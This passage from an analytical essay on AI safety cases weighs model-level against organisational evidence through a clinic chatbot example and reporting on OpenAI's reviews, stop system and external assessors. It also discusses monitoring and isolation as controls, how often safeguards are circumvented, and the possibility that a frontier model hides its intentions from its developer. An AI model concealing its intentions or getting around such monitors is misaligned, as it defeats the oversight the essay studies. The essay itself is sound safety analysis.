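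The proposal would help less when the pressure comes from executives. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes two employees who emailed executives months before the break-in to say that monitoring during tests was inadequate. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A dissent report would have given the two employees a formal hearing, but if the people with vetoes were worried about the same release date, they might have given the same answer. According to employees, the company's president and its chief information security officer made many of the daily decisions about security. Neither post is on Bu's list of reviewers, though the list may not be complete.

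A safety case could include a sub-claim that reviewers stop runs when evidence is missing, supported by a record of the runs they have stopped. OpenAI, for example, could cite the fact that it has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release of models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes two further safeguards, a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent now also needs an approved safety justification, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The same report describes Control Room, a system that can stop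 a model within 35 seconds and blocks all requests to the models if Control Room itself fails.

Outsiders will check some of this. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, whose work will complement its safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less access than Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged. Apollo, for example, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction matters most for claims about the organisation, because an assessor can test a monitoring system without talking to anyone but may only be able to learn from employees that a manager told staff to hurry.

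OpenAI's safety cases therefore cover the model and its software fairly thoroughly and the organisation partly, but they don't cover OpenAI's customers. If the clinic's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, the clinic could cite OpenAI's case in its first row, but it would have to produce the other four rows itself.

### Can paperwork hide a weak model?

Critics could object that a combined case makes it easier to get a bad model approved. The clinic might submit 200 pages, of which 190 describe rotas, training certificates and escalation policies, and a tired reviewer might not look closely at the ten about the model.

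The overall failure rate can also be low when the model is weak. Suppose the chatbot's model misses 20% of emergencies rather than 5%. If the failures are independent, the overall rate is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.4%, which is within the limit. The board would be approving the model on the assumption that nurses will catch the emergencies it misses.

Combining model-level and system-level evidence is very tempting because convincing claims about models are hard to make. *Safety Cases* (2024), which Krueger co-wrote, sets out sixteen example arguments for the safety of advanced AI and rates each on practicality, strength and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None gets full marks. One type of argument is that the model can't cause a catastrophe. McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong this argument can be when nobody fully understands the model, and the Knight essay adds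 that attacking a model to find its weaknesses can't guarantee that none remain. Another type relies on a trusted AI adviser to vouch for the model, which McDermid and colleagues consider especially prone to common mode failures.

The best reply is to set a minimum standard for each row, so that a strong result in one row can't make up for a failure in another. If the clinic decides in advance that the chatbot's model may miss no more than 5%, a model that misses 20% fails, however good the nurses are. Layered evaluation makes these standards easier to enforce because it reports the model's result separately.

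The board can also ask for the total with one safeguard removed. Without the nurses' calls, the clinic would miss 2.75% of emergencies (0.05 × 0.55), five times as many as with them. The board can then see how much depends on the night shift and decide whether the rota is reliable enough to depend on that much.

The board should also be strict about what counts as organisational evidence. A rota shows only that the clinic planned to have a nurse on duty. Attendance records are better evidence, and a drill in which the nurse has to answer a real call is better still. This standard would probably exclude most of the 190 pages, which would give the reviewer more time for the model.

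*Safety Cases* also suggests that a red team write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. McDermid and colleagues think this could have considerable merit. OpenAI's dissent report is a version of the idea, but its author works for the company, and an employee who hopes for a promotion may be less critical than an outsider.

These replies answer the objection if the clinic adopts them. The objection still holds for a combined case without minimums or an independent critic, and a regulator would be right to send such a case back.

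### Trading one level against another

The other objection is that no rule determines how much good nursing is worth in terms of model accuracy. For a single loss, the clinic can work this out. Suppose it can afford one change to bring the 55 missed emergencies per 10,000 below its limit of 50:

| Change | Missed emergencies per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Retrain the model to catch 100 more of the emergencies in which members mention every symptom | 53 |
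| Train the model to ask about other symptoms, so that half the omissions disappear | 30 |
| Get a second phone number for each member, so that nurses' calls miss 10% instead of 20% | 27.5 |

The retraining in the second row cuts the model's own miss rate from 5% to 4%, which would look like progress in a model-level report. It hardly helps members, because the checker was already catching most of the cases it fixes. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay warns, reducing hazards component by component may not reduce harm. But the third row is also a change to the model, and it nearly halves missed emergencies. The clinic should compare changes at either level by their effect on the top claim, and choose the cheapest one that meets the limit without breaking any row's minimum.

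The calculation does not cover losses of different kinds, such as missed heart attacks and unnecessary ambulance trips. Under the ethics part of the BIG argument, the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, have to accept the trade-off between them. Critics can fairly say that this is a procedure and not a rule. But once people have agreed how many unnecessary trips they would accept to avoid one missed heart attack, the clinic can write that number into the safety case, and others can check whether the clinic kept to it.

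The objection is strongest when nobody can measure how well a safeguard works. For example, no one knows the probability that a frontier model would hide its intentions from its developer. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. It makes sense to rely on safeguards that people can test, but this doesn't tell developers how much isolation they need to compensate for a given level of doubt about alignment.

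Traditional safety engineering may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or fewer, as McDermid and colleagues note, while attempts to get around AI models' safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, reaching one in a million would take six independent safeguards, and safeguards built on similar models are unlikely to be independent. A cautious reviewer can assume that any safeguard with an unknown failure rate fails every time, and then check whether the others are enough. If they are not, the developer should measure that safeguard's failure rate or add another safeguard before the run starts.
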